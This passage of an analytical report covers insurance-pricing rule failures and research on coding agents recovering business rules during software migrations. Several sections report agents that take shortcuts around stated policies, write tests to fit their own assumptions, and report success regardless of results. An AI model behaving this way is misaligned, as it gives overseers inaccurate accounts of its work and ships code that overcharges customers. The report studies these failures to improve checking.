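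Symphony is one attempt with an agent from early 2026, and a better agent might succeed. The document is also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code for the program, so it isn't a full substitute for the code. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* raises a deeper objection by treating a specification as a description of a set of programs, S. The programs that the customer would accept form another set, A. The specification is sufficient if every program in S is also in A, or S ⊆ A. It is equivalent to a single program only if S has exactly one member. Somebody who wants to convert miles to kilometres may be equally happy with a factor of 1.61 or 1.609, and then doesn't need to specify which.

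How much this helps depends on how much variation the customer will accept in the software. Two pricing engines that charge the same person different premiums can't both be right, so the insurer has to specify the calculation to the penny. It can leave open the programming language, the file layout and most of the internal design. Gonzalez's argument is therefore strong for the premium calculation and weaker for the rest of the engine. Even for the calculation, a written rule has an advantage over code, because the pricing manager can read it and object.

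Examples can replace some of the full statements. A pricing manager may find it easier to confirm that a particular customer should pay £371.03 than to judge a formula. Breunig published a software library, *whenwords*, that contains no code, only a description, about 750 conformance tests and a paragraph of instructions, from which the user's own agent writes the code. *Learnings from a No-Code Library* (Breunig, 2026) starts with this library and then looks at other such projects. But examples settle only the cases they cover, and the test in the first table doesn't cover landlords' policies. The larger projects that Breunig looked at could rely on big collections of tests because they were rebuilding existing software, such as the Python language, whereas a new discount has no such collection.

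Agents can also do much of the writing, and according to Agarwal and colleagues they already draft most specifications. Some interviewees found that reading the draft showed them what they had not yet decided. Breunig similarly concluded from building software that writing the code raises questions that lead to a better specification. A detailed specification takes less work when an agent drafts it, but somebody still has to answer these questions. Gonzalez's warning about haste also applies here, because a firm that wants specifications mainly to save time is likely to get careless ones.

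### When the tests and the specification disagree

One participant in the retreat that Thoughtworks reported on claimed that "conformance tests matter a lot more than the spec", and that the tests take precedence if the two differ. This is largely true of how agents work. An agent can run the tests and keep changing the code until they pass, but it has to interpret a prose specification. If the specification says to round half-pennies up but a test expects £371.025 to become £371.02, the agent will probably write code that produces £371.02.

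When a test conflicts with the specification, the test is not necessarily correct. A reader of *whenwords* found a test whose expected result broke the specification's rounding rule, and asked Breunig to make the two agree. Whoever notices a conflict like this has to find out what the firm meant. An agent told only to make the tests pass has no reason to stop, so the team needs to tell it explicitly to report conflicts and leave both the test and the specification unchanged until somebody decides.

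In a regulated industry, the specification and the tests must both comply with the law. Suppose an insurer's specification limits the home-and-car discount to customers who are new to its car insurance, and the tests and code match the specification. A renewing car customer who also insures their home would then pay about 11% more than an equivalent new customer, which the British rule on renewal prices forbids. Passing the tests would be no defence, because the insurer based them on a misreading of the law.

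Legal rules are rarely precise enough to run as tests, so copying the law into the specification doesn't remove the need to interpret it. The insurer has to decide what makes a new customer "equivalent" before anyone can write a test with an expected premium. For rules like this, the specification should record which legal duty each test checks and who approved the interpretation. If the regulator later interprets the duty differently, the insurer can find the affected tests and change them together with the code.

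## Rules that go missing: insurance pricing

Australian insurers have had to repay customers hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because their pricing engines applied discounts before a price floor instead of after it.

### How an insurer builds a premium

A pricing engine starts from a base rate, which is the same for every customer. It multiplies this by rating factors, numbers that reflect how much a customer's age, car or address raises or lowers the expected cost of claims. Actuaries choose the numbers so that premiums cover claims and other costs and leave a margin for profit. The engine then applies discounts, adds taxes and rounds the result.

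Many insurers also limit how low or high a premium can go. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how insurers treat customers, describes the limits common in Australia in *When the price is not right* (2023). A minimum premium is a fixed price floor, often set to keep a policy profitable. A "cup" is a floor based on last year's premium, so a renewing customer's price can't fall by more than, say, 10%. A cap limits increases in the same way.

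With invented numbers, the home-and-car customer's premium might come about like this:

| Step | Calculation | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | £272.00 |
| Driver's age | × 1.25 | £340.00 |
| Area | × 1.25 | £425.00 |
| Price floor of £300 | No effect | £425.00 |
| 3% off for paying yearly | × 0.97 | £412.25 |
| 10% off for home insurance | × 0.9, rounded | £371.03 |
| 12% tax | × 1.12, rounded | £415.55 |

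Each step is easy to program, but small choices affect the final price. Rounding half-pennies to the nearest even penny would lower the price to £415.54. ASIC also found that some insurers add random factors to the calculation to stop outsiders from copying prices in bulk from their websites. The same customer may then get different prices from the same inputs, which makes the pricing engine harder to check.

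### The law on top of the formula

Some insurance prices need a regulator's approval before an insurer may charge them. In New South Wales this applies to compulsory third-party (CTP) insurance, which covers people injured in road accidents. Libatique (2026) reports in *Special SIRA licence conditions target NRMA CTP pricing controls* that an insurer commits a breach if it charges a premium that the State Insurance Regulatory Authority (SIRA) has not approved. This can happen even if the pricing engine calculated the premium exactly as the insurer intended.

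Britain and Ireland ban "price walking", in which an insurer raises a customer's price at successive renewals. To follow the British rule, the pricing engine must calculate the renewal price R and the equivalent new-customer price N, which nobody has quoted to the customer, and keep R no higher than N.

Other rules limit price optimisation, which means setting prices partly by how likely customers are to shop around. Rabb (2026), in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, reports that West Virginia's insurance commissioner warned insurers against it in October 2026, more than ten years after regulators in 11 other states did. The Insurance Information Institute, which speaks for the industry, says that no American property or casualty insurer uses price optimisation. A coding agent could still introduce it by accident. If a pricing manager asks for a model that maximises income from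 renewals, and the data show which customers compare prices, the model may charge the others more.

Australian law also forbids insurers to mislead customers about prices, so they must honour the discounts they advertise, and each discount becomes a business rule. ASIC gives the example of Jessie, an invented customer whose insurer promises her 15% off for loyalty but charges her 20% more at renewal than a new customer with the same risk. If the discount comes off the higher price, Jessie pays 1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02 times what the new customer pays, even though both calculations work as designed. Real differences have been similar to that 20%. Australia's competition regulator found that in 2018 renewing customers paid on average 7–24% more than new ones for combined home and contents insurance.

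### The discount and the floor

In an example from ASIC, an insurer advertises a 10% discount and has a price floor of $95, and a customer's premium is $100 before the discount. If the pricing engine applies the discount first, the premium falls to $90, the floor raises it to $95, and the customer gets only half of the discount. If the engine applies the floor first, the floor has no effect because $100 is above $95, so the customer gets the full discount and pays $90.

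To generalise, let B be the premium before the discount, F the floor, and d the discount as a fraction. If the insurer has promised the full discount, the right price is

(1 − d) × max(B, F)

where max means the larger of the two. An engine that applies the discount first charges

max((1 − d) × B, F)

The two prices are the same if B is at least F/(1 − d), which is $95/0.9, or $105.56, in this example. Below that, the engine overcharges by F − (1 − d)B if B is above the floor, and by dF if B is at or below it.

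| Premium before discount | Discount first (wrong) | Floor first (right) | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $95.00 | $85.50 | $9.50 |
| $95 | $95.00 | $85.50 | $9.50 |
| $100 | $95.00 | $90.00 | $5.00 |
| $105 | $95.00 | $94.50 | $0.50 |
| $120 | $108.00 | $108.00 | None |

A test with a premium of $120 therefore passes whichever order the programmer chose. Larger discounts widen the range of premiums in which the order matters. At 30% off, the engine overcharges everyone whose premium is below $135.71, by up to $28.50, so customers with the largest discounts lose the most.

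The wrong order is also the more natural one to program. ASIC defines a price floor as a constraint to ensure "the premium does not fall below a certain level", and a programmer who takes that literally will apply the floor last. In the order that ASIC wants, the customer pays $90, which is less than the $95 "minimum", so the minimum must mean the lowest premium before discounts. A specification that gives only "10% off" and "minimum premium $95" has a business-rule gap because it omits the order, and the wording that settles the order may be in an advertisement that the programmer has never seen.

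An insurer could instead keep applying the floor last and tell customers that it may reduce their discount. The order is therefore a legal and commercial decision as well as a technical one. ASIC is sceptical of relying on this disclosure, because customers often don't understand terms such as "minimum premium" and insurers tend to put "minimum premiums may apply" at the bottom of a web page or deep in a long document.

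### What the errors cost

In October 2021 ASIC called on all general insurers to check whether customers had received the discounts they expected. It then wrote to 11 insurers, which held 68% of the market. Their reviews found that they had overcharged more than 5.6 million customers on over 6.5 million policies. Estimated remediation was more than A$815 million, including interest, fees and taxes, or about A$125 per policy.

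Misapplied price floors accounted for more than A$379 million of this, and six of the 11 insurers found the problem in their own pricing. ASIC gives two usual reasons, calculating in the wrong order and poor disclosure, but does not say how much of the money is due to each. The totals were estimates because some insurers were still investigating in June 2023.

The insurers could have known about the risk, because ASIC had warned in 2015 that minimum premiums could reduce no-claims discounts. The rule was public, but the instructions for the software did not include it. Some insurers failed to check their own pricing even after competitors announced large repayments.

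One reason is that some insurers had no central record of what they had promised. To find out, the 11 insurers examined more than 300,000 documents and tested about 2,000 promises. Some were discounts the insurer had never meant to offer, and others were short promotions worded as if they were permanent. Departments also worked separately. At one insurer, the legal team had to approve marketing material that contained pricing promises, but nobody had clearly documented this requirement, so other teams consulted the lawyers only when they saw a problem.

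Other failures came from the calculation itself. ASIC found that some engines miscalculated the result when one discount was a fixed sum and another a percentage, the same ambiguity that produced the £342 and £340 premiums in the previous section. Some insurers took the discount off only part of the premium without making this clear. At one insurer, the system sometimes applied the wrong no-claims discount if the insurer had changed its view, shortly before renewal, of who was at fault in a claim. Staff corrected the price by hand, but only after the customer asked.

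Manual overrides, where somebody replaced the engine's result, also caused problems. One insurer's data contained 13.5 million overrides, of which about 12.5 million had no recorded reason. Nobody could tell whether those discounts were correct. Another insurer tried to recalculate a sample of old home-insurance premiums and matched what customers had paid in only 60% of cases. It attributed the mismatches to poor data, unclear past discount rates, overrides and rounding.

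Discounts for holding several policies, such as home and car, were particularly hard to deliver. One insurer told ASIC that it had never offered a home-and-car discount because it knew its systems might fail to apply it. While reviewing call-centre calls, another insurer found that its staff or systems had not applied some multi-policy codes when home policies began. Further investigation put the cost to customers at A$3.4 million.

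Insurers changed both their software and their promises to fix mismatches between the two. Some moved the discount so that minimum premiums no longer reduced it. The 11 insurers also updated more than 530 web pages and other promotional material, and revised or reissued 115 policy and disclosure documents. One insurer had advertised a range of discounts from the start to allow for the different results its software could produce.

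### Insurance Australia Limited

The best-documented case involves Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), which sells policies under the NRMA Insurance brand. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023), the Federal Court of Australia ordered IAL to pay a A$40 million penalty for misleading customers about their discounts. According to ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023), no court had imposed a larger penalty on an insurer for breaking Australia's consumer protection laws for financial services.

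IAL used a "cup", which limited how far a customer's premium could fall at renewal. Suppose the limit was 10% and a customer had paid $1,000 last year, so the new premium could not go below $900. If this year's premium was $1,000 before a 20% discount, the customer should have paid $800. IAL's engine would instead have raised the pre-discount premium to $900/0.8 = $1,125, taken off 20%, and charged $900. Applying a $900 floor after the discount would have produced the same price. But the renewal certificate would have listed a premium of $1,125 and a 20% discount, so a customer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct.

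The cup affected about 1.785 million renewals between March 2014 and September 2019. Some were affected because the engine calculated the new premium from the previous year's inflated one. Customers missed out on A$60.2 million in discounts, or A$71.4 million with taxes and levies. The average before tax was about A$34 per renewal, roughly 5% of what these customers paid, which few people would notice. The penalty covers only the period from October 2015 because the law limits how far back penalties can apply.

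The Federal Court of Australia found that IAL had designed and approved the cup intentionally, partly to avoid losing profit when a project simplified its discounts and made some of them much larger. Staff knew that the cup would reduce discounts, and some raised concerns. The court accepted that IAL did not intend to mislead, but none of the committees that first approved the cup directly addressed whether customers would be able to see its effect. IAL investigated only after an outside service provider, which had seen the problem at another insurer, alerted it in 2019.

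The pricing engine worked as IAL had designed it, so a developer who compared the code with the design would have found nothing wrong. But the design conflicted with the guide in which IAL explained to customers how it calculated their premiums. Somebody with the authority to stop the change had to read both documents and see the conflict.

### Direct Line and NRMA Insurance

In 2023 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced that the insurer Direct Line had charged some renewing home and motor customers more than it would have charged them as new customers. Direct Line knew that British pricing rules prohibited this. It agreed to find and compensate the affected customers, the first such formal agreement under those rules. The company put the cost at about £30 million and blamed an error in how it calculated the equivalent new-customer price.

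Such an error can let an illegal renewal price pass the check, even if the check itself is coded correctly. Suppose the correct new-customer price N is £400, but the engine leaves out an introductory discount and calculates £420. A renewal price R of £415 then passes the check that R does not exceed N, although it is £15 above the legal limit.

IAL has since reported that it charged premiums without approval, failed to give some customers their discounts, and paid incorrect refunds on its CTP insurance in New South Wales, again under the NRMA brand. It said the problems surfaced while it was moving from its legacy premium system to a new one. SIRA imposed special licence conditions from 31 March 2026, according to Libatique. IAL must have an independent party review the controls in its current system, and must complete another review within six months of fully introducing the new one. SIRA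 also issued a A$10,000 penalty because NRMA Insurance gave customers inaccurate pricing information on CTP renewals.

In October 2026 SIRA penalised the insurer A$479,500 for eight CTP pricing failures. *One data error, $12 million overcharged* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that one of these failures overcharged 41,000 policyholders by an estimated A$12.2 million, or about A$300 each. *Thousands NSW drivers overcharged in green slip postcode blunder* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that NRMA Insurance had used incorrect risk ratings for the places where customers kept their vehicles. This may be the same error. If so, the formula could have been right throughout, because the engine looks up the rating factor for an area in a table.

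### Whether agents would miss such rules more often

There is no evidence that AI-written code played a part in any of these failures. IAL's cup dates from 2014, before coding agents existed. Human teams missed these rules, or saw the conflict and went ahead anyway, so an insurer comparing agents with its own staff shouldn't assume the staff would get the price right.

However, the cases don't show how often people make such mistakes. The 11 Australian insurers reported more than 600 suspected pricing failures, but more than one report may concern the same promise. Many insurers also tested only a sample of their promises, so the insurers made more than the 2,000 promises they tested. Without an error rate for people, it is hard to say whether agents are better or worse.

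The tests by Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents often fail to ask when their instructions are incomplete, which might make such gaps more common. An agent that reads "10% off" and "minimum premium $95" can choose which to apply first, write tests that match that choice, and report success. It may also copy an existing mistake. If the existing discount for claim-free driving comes before the floor, the easiest way to add the home-and-car discount is to put it in the same place, and a human developer could easily do the same.

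Cheaper code could also mean more errors in total, even if each change becomes safer. Suppose one pricing change in 50 has a gap when people write the code, and one in 100 when agents do. An insurer that makes 100 changes a year with people and 300 with agents would go from two gaps to three. More discounts also mean more combinations to think about. ASIC concluded that much of the complexity in insurers' pricing was unnecessary and raised the risk of errors, and several insurers simplified their pricing in response. If new discounts cost almost nothing to build, insurers have less reason to keep their pricing simple.

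However, agents could do some of the work the Australian insurers neglected. An agent could read every advertisement, policy document and call-centre script, list the promises, and compare each with the pricing code. It could also build a pricing emulator, a program that recalculates past premiums, as some insurers had to do during their reviews. Both tasks depend on what the harness lets the agent see. An agent with access only to the code would be as isolated from the marketing department as the programmers were.

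The problem may also be in an agent's training data already, since ASIC published its example in 2023. It would be easy to test whether this helps by giving an agent the discount and the floor without saying which to apply first, and counting how often it asks. The public warning of 2015 didn't help the insurers that ignored it, but a firm can require an agent to ask questions before it builds anything, which greatly improved the results in the study by Li and colleagues. Someone who knows what the insurer promised customers still has to answer those questions.

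Agents therefore seem likely to reduce gaps of this kind where a rule is written down and the agent can read it, and to add to them where an insurer offers more discounts because code costs less to produce. Neither effect would have made much difference to IAL's cup, which stayed in place for more than five years although some of the staff who worked on it objected. An agent could have pointed out the same conflict, but managers could have overruled it too. If an agent had built the cup without comment, fewer people would have been in a position to object.

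## Whether agents can recover rules nobody wrote down

When an insurer replaces its pricing engine, the new one must follow rules that may not be documented anywhere. The old code is often the best remaining record of them, and a coding agent can read all of it. The number of rules the agent recovers depends on their form.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit rules

An explicit rule appears directly in the code, for example as a check that rejects drivers under 17. An implicit rule also changes the result, but it follows from a default value, an optional parameter, or a setting that the program loads at start-up, and isn't written as a rule. Tacit knowledge is known only to people and isn't in the code.

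The same business rule can take any of these forms. Suppose again that caravan cover doesn't count as home insurance for the home-and-car discount:

| Form | How the insurer applies the caravan rule | What an agent needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The engine checks whether the home policy is caravan cover and, if so, refuses the discount. | The file that contains the check |
| Implicit | The engine looks up only home policies with a product code below 900. Caravan cover has code 950. | The lookup, and a list of what the product codes mean |
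| Tacit | The engine gives the discount, and pricing staff remove it by hand. | Somebody in the pricing department |

Reading the code is enough to recover the explicit form but may not be enough for the implicit form, because the list of product codes could be in a database that the agent can't open. Even an agent that finds the limit of 900 can't tell whether somebody chose it to exclude caravans, chose it for a reason that no longer applies, or made a mistake. The reason for a rule can therefore be tacit even when the rule is in the code.

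The insurer's records may show manual corrections, but often without the reasons for them. One Australian insurer, for example, had millions of unexplained overrides.

### What an agent left out of a migration

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on implicit rules. The researchers studied a system that more than 200 clients use to manage shopping malls. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. They had Claude Code rewrite 12 of its features, about 36,000 lines in total, in C#. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, the older of the two models in METR's November pilot.

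For each feature, the agent received the old code, a description of it, and instructions on how to structure the new version. It could revise its own work but got a single prompt and no human feedback. Before the migration, Alves, who maintains the system, listed 331 items that the new code needed to reproduce. Of these, 160 were rules, such as validations and calculations, and 171 were database operations. After the migration, Alves compared the old and new versions item by item.

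| Complexity of the feature | Features | Rules reproduced | Database operations reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 33 of 40 (83%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Medium | 4 | 52 of 61 (85%) | 50 of 65 (77%) |
| High | 2 | 25 of 59 (42%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| All | 12 | 110 of 160 (69%) | 121 of 171 (71%) |

All 12 migrations together took 59 minutes and cost $50.29. The agent reproduced 70% of the items overall but did much worse on the two complex features. It missed rules in the simple features about as often as in the medium ones. Alves and colleagues attribute this to where the rules were in the code. Three of the four medium features kept their rules together in well-organised parts. In the simple features, most of the rules the agent missed were scattered through the code behind the on-screen forms.

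The agent usually carried over explicit validations. The rules it dropped from the simple features included these:

- An optional parameter called NaoEnergia ("not energy") removes energy from a list of consumption types when it is switched on.
- The system refuses to delete certain consumption codes. Some are system defaults, and another comes from a setting, cfg_codigotr, that the program loads from the database at start-up.
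- A query loads only brands whose number is above zero (IdMarca > 0), which keeps invalid records out of the list. The agent also dropped a similar filter for colours.

None of these is hard to program, and the agent had the source code that contained them. The start-up setting is a partial exception because its value is in the database, so the source code shows that some consumption code is protected, but not which one.

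Of the 100 items the agent failed to reproduce, 94 were missing and six were present but wrong. The largest group, 42 items, belonged to neighbouring modules such as data imports, reports and notifications. The old purchasing feature, for example, could e-mail the people who had to approve a request and keep it pending until they did. The new version saved the request as open and notified nobody. A reviewer who reads only the new code could easily miss the omission, because the lines that are there look reasonable.

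Alves and colleagues based the finding about implicit rules on examples and did not sort all 160 rules into explicit and implicit to compare the rates. The rates they report seem reliable, since a second engineer judged the same rules independently and agreed on 149. However, only two features were complex, and newer models or a few rounds of feedback would probably improve the results. The list of rules also came from the code, so the study can't measure the loss of tacit knowledge.

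### Listing the rules before writing the code

Alves and colleagues had the agent convert old code directly into new code. Other researchers have agents list the rules first, so people can check the list before any new code exists.

*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) divides the work among four agents. One extracts the rules from the old code. Another arranges them in a graph of steps, each with conditions that must hold before and after it. A third writes new Python code from the graph, and a fourth tests the code and returns any failures for correction, up to three times. The paper evaluates this system on eight scenarios, seven from telecommunications and one from banking, with 106 rules in total. Each scenario had 195–310 lines of old code and at least three implicit rules.

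In the seven telecommunications scenarios, the agents extracted 83 of the 91 rules, or 91%, into the graph. One of the 83 was an implicit exemption that let suspended accounts, which the system normally blocks, go ahead with an order to disconnect. Ahmed and Galib publish no separate rates for explicit and implicit rules, but the scenarios have at least 30 implicit rules, so even if all eight missed rules were implicit, the agents found nearly three quarters of the implicit ones.

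The new code did much worse than the list of rules. Code from the four agents passed an average of 9.4% of the tests with the small model GPT-4o-mini, 8.1% with GPT-4o and 19.4% with GPT-5.3-codex, while code from a single prompt passed none with any model. Without the corrections, the four agents' code passed no tests with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.3-codex, and 5.6% with GPT-4o. Ahmed and Galib did not try a single prompt with the same corrections, so their results don't show how much listing the rules first contributed. The tests expected a particular program structure, and code that applied a rule correctly could still fail if its structure was different, so the low scores don't mean that most rules were lost.

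These programs are tiny compared with a pricing engine. In *From Code to Requirements*, Agrawal, Das and colleagues (2026) at the IT services firm Cognizant applied a similar idea to a large company's Java software. Conventional analysis tools first search the code for conditions, thresholds and validation checks. A language model then translates the results into plain English, and other agents compare them with tests, configuration files and documentation. The system extracted 1,612 business rules from 14 services. On average, each service took just under nine minutes and cost about $0.07 in model fees.

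Agrawal and colleagues checked whether the rules were real against defect records the system had never seen, in which developers often note which rule the software broke. Across more than 100 defects in five services, an AI model matched 115 of the extracted rules to rules developers had named. This is good evidence that the system did not invent those 115. It doesn't show how many rules the system missed, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify completeness.

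Implicit rules are the ones likely to be missed. Agrawal and colleagues say their method does not adequately cover behaviour determined only at runtime, or rules outside the application code, such as procedures stored in a database. They also claim a cost saving of more than 98%, but they calculated the cost of manual work from a model instead of measuring it. They allow one hour of human review per service, and services average 115 rules, so a reviewer has about 31 seconds for each rule. That is enough time to notice an odd sentence, but not to check it with the pricing department.

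### Learning rules by rewriting existing code

Some rules are hard to extract by reading code because they require two distant parts of a program to agree. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that added a standard template to each query before encoding it. Documents had to go through the same template or the search would match them poorly, but this rule was not written anywhere in the code. An agent asked to write the document-handling part left the template out, and its code ran without errors but failed every test.

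Jiang and colleagues first tested whether giving an agent more to read would help. The agent OpenHands, with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the tasks in KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks (131, judging by the scores) from 25 specialised projects. Giving the agent the source code of everything its solution had to use raised this to roughly 23%. Having it also explore the project and summarise what it learned added very little. The agent often failed to detect that information was missing, so nothing prompted it to search.

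PRAXIS therefore makes the agent practise:

1. It picks existing functions that contain business logic or have many connections to other code, and removes the code inside them.
2. The agent rewrites each function from a description.
3. PRAXIS runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent every difference. The agent gets up to three rounds of correction.
4. The agent turns what it learned into short notes, each with the situation in which it applies and the evidence for it.
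5. When an agent later opens related code, PRAXIS shows it the relevant notes without waiting for it to ask.

An insurer could have an agent rewrite the lookup for home policies. If the agent's version includes caravan cover and the old one doesn't, the difference reveals the old lookup's limit on product codes.

These notes raised the success rate of OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 19.1% to 32.1%. The best rival method reached 27.5%, as did PRAXIS when the agent took its notes from the source code instead of practising. The gain depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 had the best result, rising from 16.0% to 42.8%, but still failed more than half of the tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

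Jiang and colleagues call what the agent learns "tacit knowledge". Much of it is implicit knowledge in the sense used here, because the agent recovers it from the behaviour of existing code. PRAXIS can't learn that staff remove a discount by hand, or what the insurer wants from a discount that nobody has built. It also treats the old function as correct, so if the old engine applies a discount before the price floor, the agent will learn that order as a rule.

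### When the agent has the rule and still gets it wrong

An agent can find a rule and still write code that doesn't follow it. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave an agent 20 tasks in Odoo, a program companies use to manage sales, stock and staff. They tested it with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task came with a policy to order only from American vendors. The database held each vendor's country, but the agent wrote code that accepted vendors with "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names. That code would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and reject an American one called Smith & Sons.

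The agent had understood the policy but then used a shortcut that only roughly matched it. Ivanov and colleagues attribute such failures to the feedback agents get. A misspelt field name produces an error message, so the agent corrects it. A filter on the wrong field runs without an error, so the agent gets no sign that it has broken the policy. In other tasks the agent ignored a stated rule, such as a requirement that days off be consecutive. It almost always reported success, whatever the result.

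An agent could take the same shortcut with the home-and-car discount by looking for "Home" in the product name to identify home insurance. That would wrongly include caravan cover sold under the home-insurance brand. Ordinary test customers wouldn't expose this error, so the tests need a customer whose caravan policy has "Home" in its name. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may take fewer shortcuts, but keeping such a test takes little effort.

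Agents can also follow common industry practice instead of a firm's own rules. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes UNDERWRITE, a benchmark set in a fictional American insurer. The agent helps an underwriter, who decides which businesses to insure and on what terms. It can read the insurer's guidelines and search its database, but it must ask the underwriter, played by another model, for missing facts. Insurance professionals helped design the tasks. To decide whether an applicant is a small business, for instance, the agent must translate a 2022 industry code into its 2012 equivalent, because the size limits use the older codes.

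Across 300 tasks, the 13 models gave the correct answer between 30% and about 90% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate. Dsouza and colleagues had two models rate how surprising each correct answer would be to somebody without the insurer's documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on nearly all of the tasks with the least surprising answers but on only 66% of those with the most surprising answers. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. In 58–66% of the cases where GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano were asked to recommend products, they named types of insurance that other insurers commonly offer but this one doesn't sell.

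The tasks involved advising underwriters rather than writing code, and the insurer's rules were all available in writing, so the errors don't show whether agents can find unwritten rules. They suggest that an agent is most likely to go wrong where an insurer departs from common practice, though the gap was small for the best model. Reliability was a separate problem, as correctness fell by roughly 20% when Dsouza and colleagues ran the tasks up to four times and required the right answer every time.

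### Comparing the new software with the old

Agents may drop implicit rules without detecting the omission, so a firm needs a check that works even if nobody has listed those rules. Participants at the retreat that Thoughtworks reported on described a three-layer check for high-stakes migrations, in which each layer compares what the old and new software do.

The check starts with characterization tests, which record what the old system does. The insurer runs thousands of invented customers through its old pricing engine and saves the premiums, which the new engine must then reproduce. Agents can help choose the customers. At American Express, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) compared programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that still runs core banking systems, with versions generated in Java (*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*). An agent searched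 repeatedly for inputs that would reach untested branches, the alternative paths the code can take after each condition.

They tried this on three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. The tests reached nearly every branch of the two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in the company's internal one. The old and new versions agreed in every test that the method accepted. But about one in 12 of the internal program's branches remained untested, and those could contain a rarely used rule.

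Symbolic execution, the next layer, looks for such branches mathematically. A tool runs the program with symbols in place of numbers, works out the conditions for each path, and solves for an input that meets them. Suppose the old engine takes 10% off a premium B and then applies a floor of $95. The tool finds one path where 0.9 × B is at least $95 and another where it is less. The boundary is at about B = $105.56, so the tool might generate one customer with a premium of $120 and another with a premium of $100.

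The method has limits on old languages. *SEDCoT* (2026) reports that no open-source tool of this kind generates tests directly from COBOL. It first converts the COBOL automatically into another language, and adds tests from a language model where symbolic execution works poorly. Some researchers try to prove that the COBOL program and its translation always agree. *IRONPROOF* (2026) uses a program called a solver, which either proves that the translation matches a mathematical representation of the COBOL or returns an input on which they differ. No method can do this for every possible pair of programs, and *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) rejects formal proof as impractical for its own translations, partly because COBOL and Java differ so much.

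The last layer, which the participants called "back tests", replays real production data. The insurer feeds last year's quotes and renewals through the new engine and compares the premiums with those the old engine produced. Real data contain oddities that nobody thinks to invent. A test database with only valid brands would not reveal the missing IdMarca filter in the shopping-mall system, but a copy of the production database probably would. Replay also exercises the settings the old system used, provided the insurer kept them, but it can't cover events that didn't happen that year.

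The three layers complement each other and together should catch most of the omissions that Alves and colleagues found. This is an inference, because Thoughtworks gives no figures on how many errors each layer catches. The comparison is easiest when the new software keeps the structure of the old. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) notes that methods like the one at American Express imply a like-for-like migration, which limits how far a firm can redesign the software during the migration.

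### Old mistakes that pass the check

All three layers treat the old software as correct. If the old engine wrongly applies a 10% discount before a $95 floor, a customer whose premium is $100 before the discount pays $95 instead of $90. The characterization tests record $95 as the right answer. Symbolic execution generates more customers near the floor, also with wrong premiums, and the replay adds thousands of real customers whom the insurer overcharged. If a developer then corrects the order, every layer reports an error, and an agent told to remove all differences would bring the overcharge back.

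Extracting the rules first doesn't solve this by itself. When sources conflict, the system that Agrawal and colleagues built generally gives existing tests priority over documentation, and corrects its account to match how the software behaves in production. That is sensible if the documentation is out of date, but if the document is a guide that promises customers the full discount, the system could write the wrong order into the new specification, with an old test as evidence.

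The insurer therefore also needs conformance tests based on its promises to customers and on the law. Where they disagree with the characterization tests, they should take precedence. Also running the conformance tests on the old engine would show whether it has been overcharging people, in which case the insurer may owe them remediation. Migrations can reveal such errors, as one did at Insurance Australia Limited, if somebody investigates the differences.

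An agent can sort the differences between the engines, trace each to a line of code, and draft the question that somebody has to answer. It can also list every unexplained number in the old code, such as the product-code limit of 900, so that the insurer can ask experienced staff about it before they retire. In *From Black Box to Blueprint*, Palanisamy and Thiagarajan (2025) used AI to work out what a legacy system did and still found human validation central to trusting the results. An agent can tell from the code that the old engine ignores caravan policies, but only people or records outside the code can confirm that the insurer intended this.

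## Deciding the structure: where rules live and what agents may change

The caravan rule was hard to recover because it existed only as a limit on product codes. An insurer building a new pricing engine can avoid this problem by having its architect decide in advance where each kind of rule belongs.

### Decisions that are costly to reverse

Software architecture is the set of decisions about a system's structure that are hard to reverse. For example, the insurer must decide whether the pricing engine looks up home policies itself or receives the answer from another system, and that decision is hard to reverse because other teams will build on it. Detailed design covers the choices that a developer can change later without disturbing the rest of the system, such as the name of the function that does the lookup.

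Coding agents make some architectural decisions easier to reverse, such as the choice of programming language for a small component. Other decisions stay hard to reverse no matter how easy it becomes to write code. For example, if the engine stores each customer's final premium but not the rates used to calculate it, an agent may be unable to reconstruct those rates three years later.

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics. They agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, answer for them, and write the rules that agents follow. They also agreed that people should supervise agents more closely where a decision is uncertain and hard to change. One participant thought people could remain responsible for a component without knowing its internals, provided it was well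 contained and its properties could be measured from outside. By that reasoning, an insurer could keep the premium calculation in one small component that people know thoroughly, and give agents more freedom with the quote screens. The participants' views come from a single 90-minute session, and the 18 who completed a questionnaire had a median of five years' experience in architecture.

### Four places for a pricing rule

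The insurer could put the home-and-car discount in any of these places:

- Scattered program code. The multiplication by 0.9 appears in the code for new quotes, again in the code for renewals, and perhaps again in the call-centre software.
- A rate table. The code looks up the percentage in a table, where the discount is one row.
- A decision table. The rows contain the conditions as well as the percentages, with the dates between which each row applies. A program called a rules engine finds the row that matches the customer.
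- A model's instructions. A language model reads a sentence about the discount each time a customer asks for a price, and applies it.

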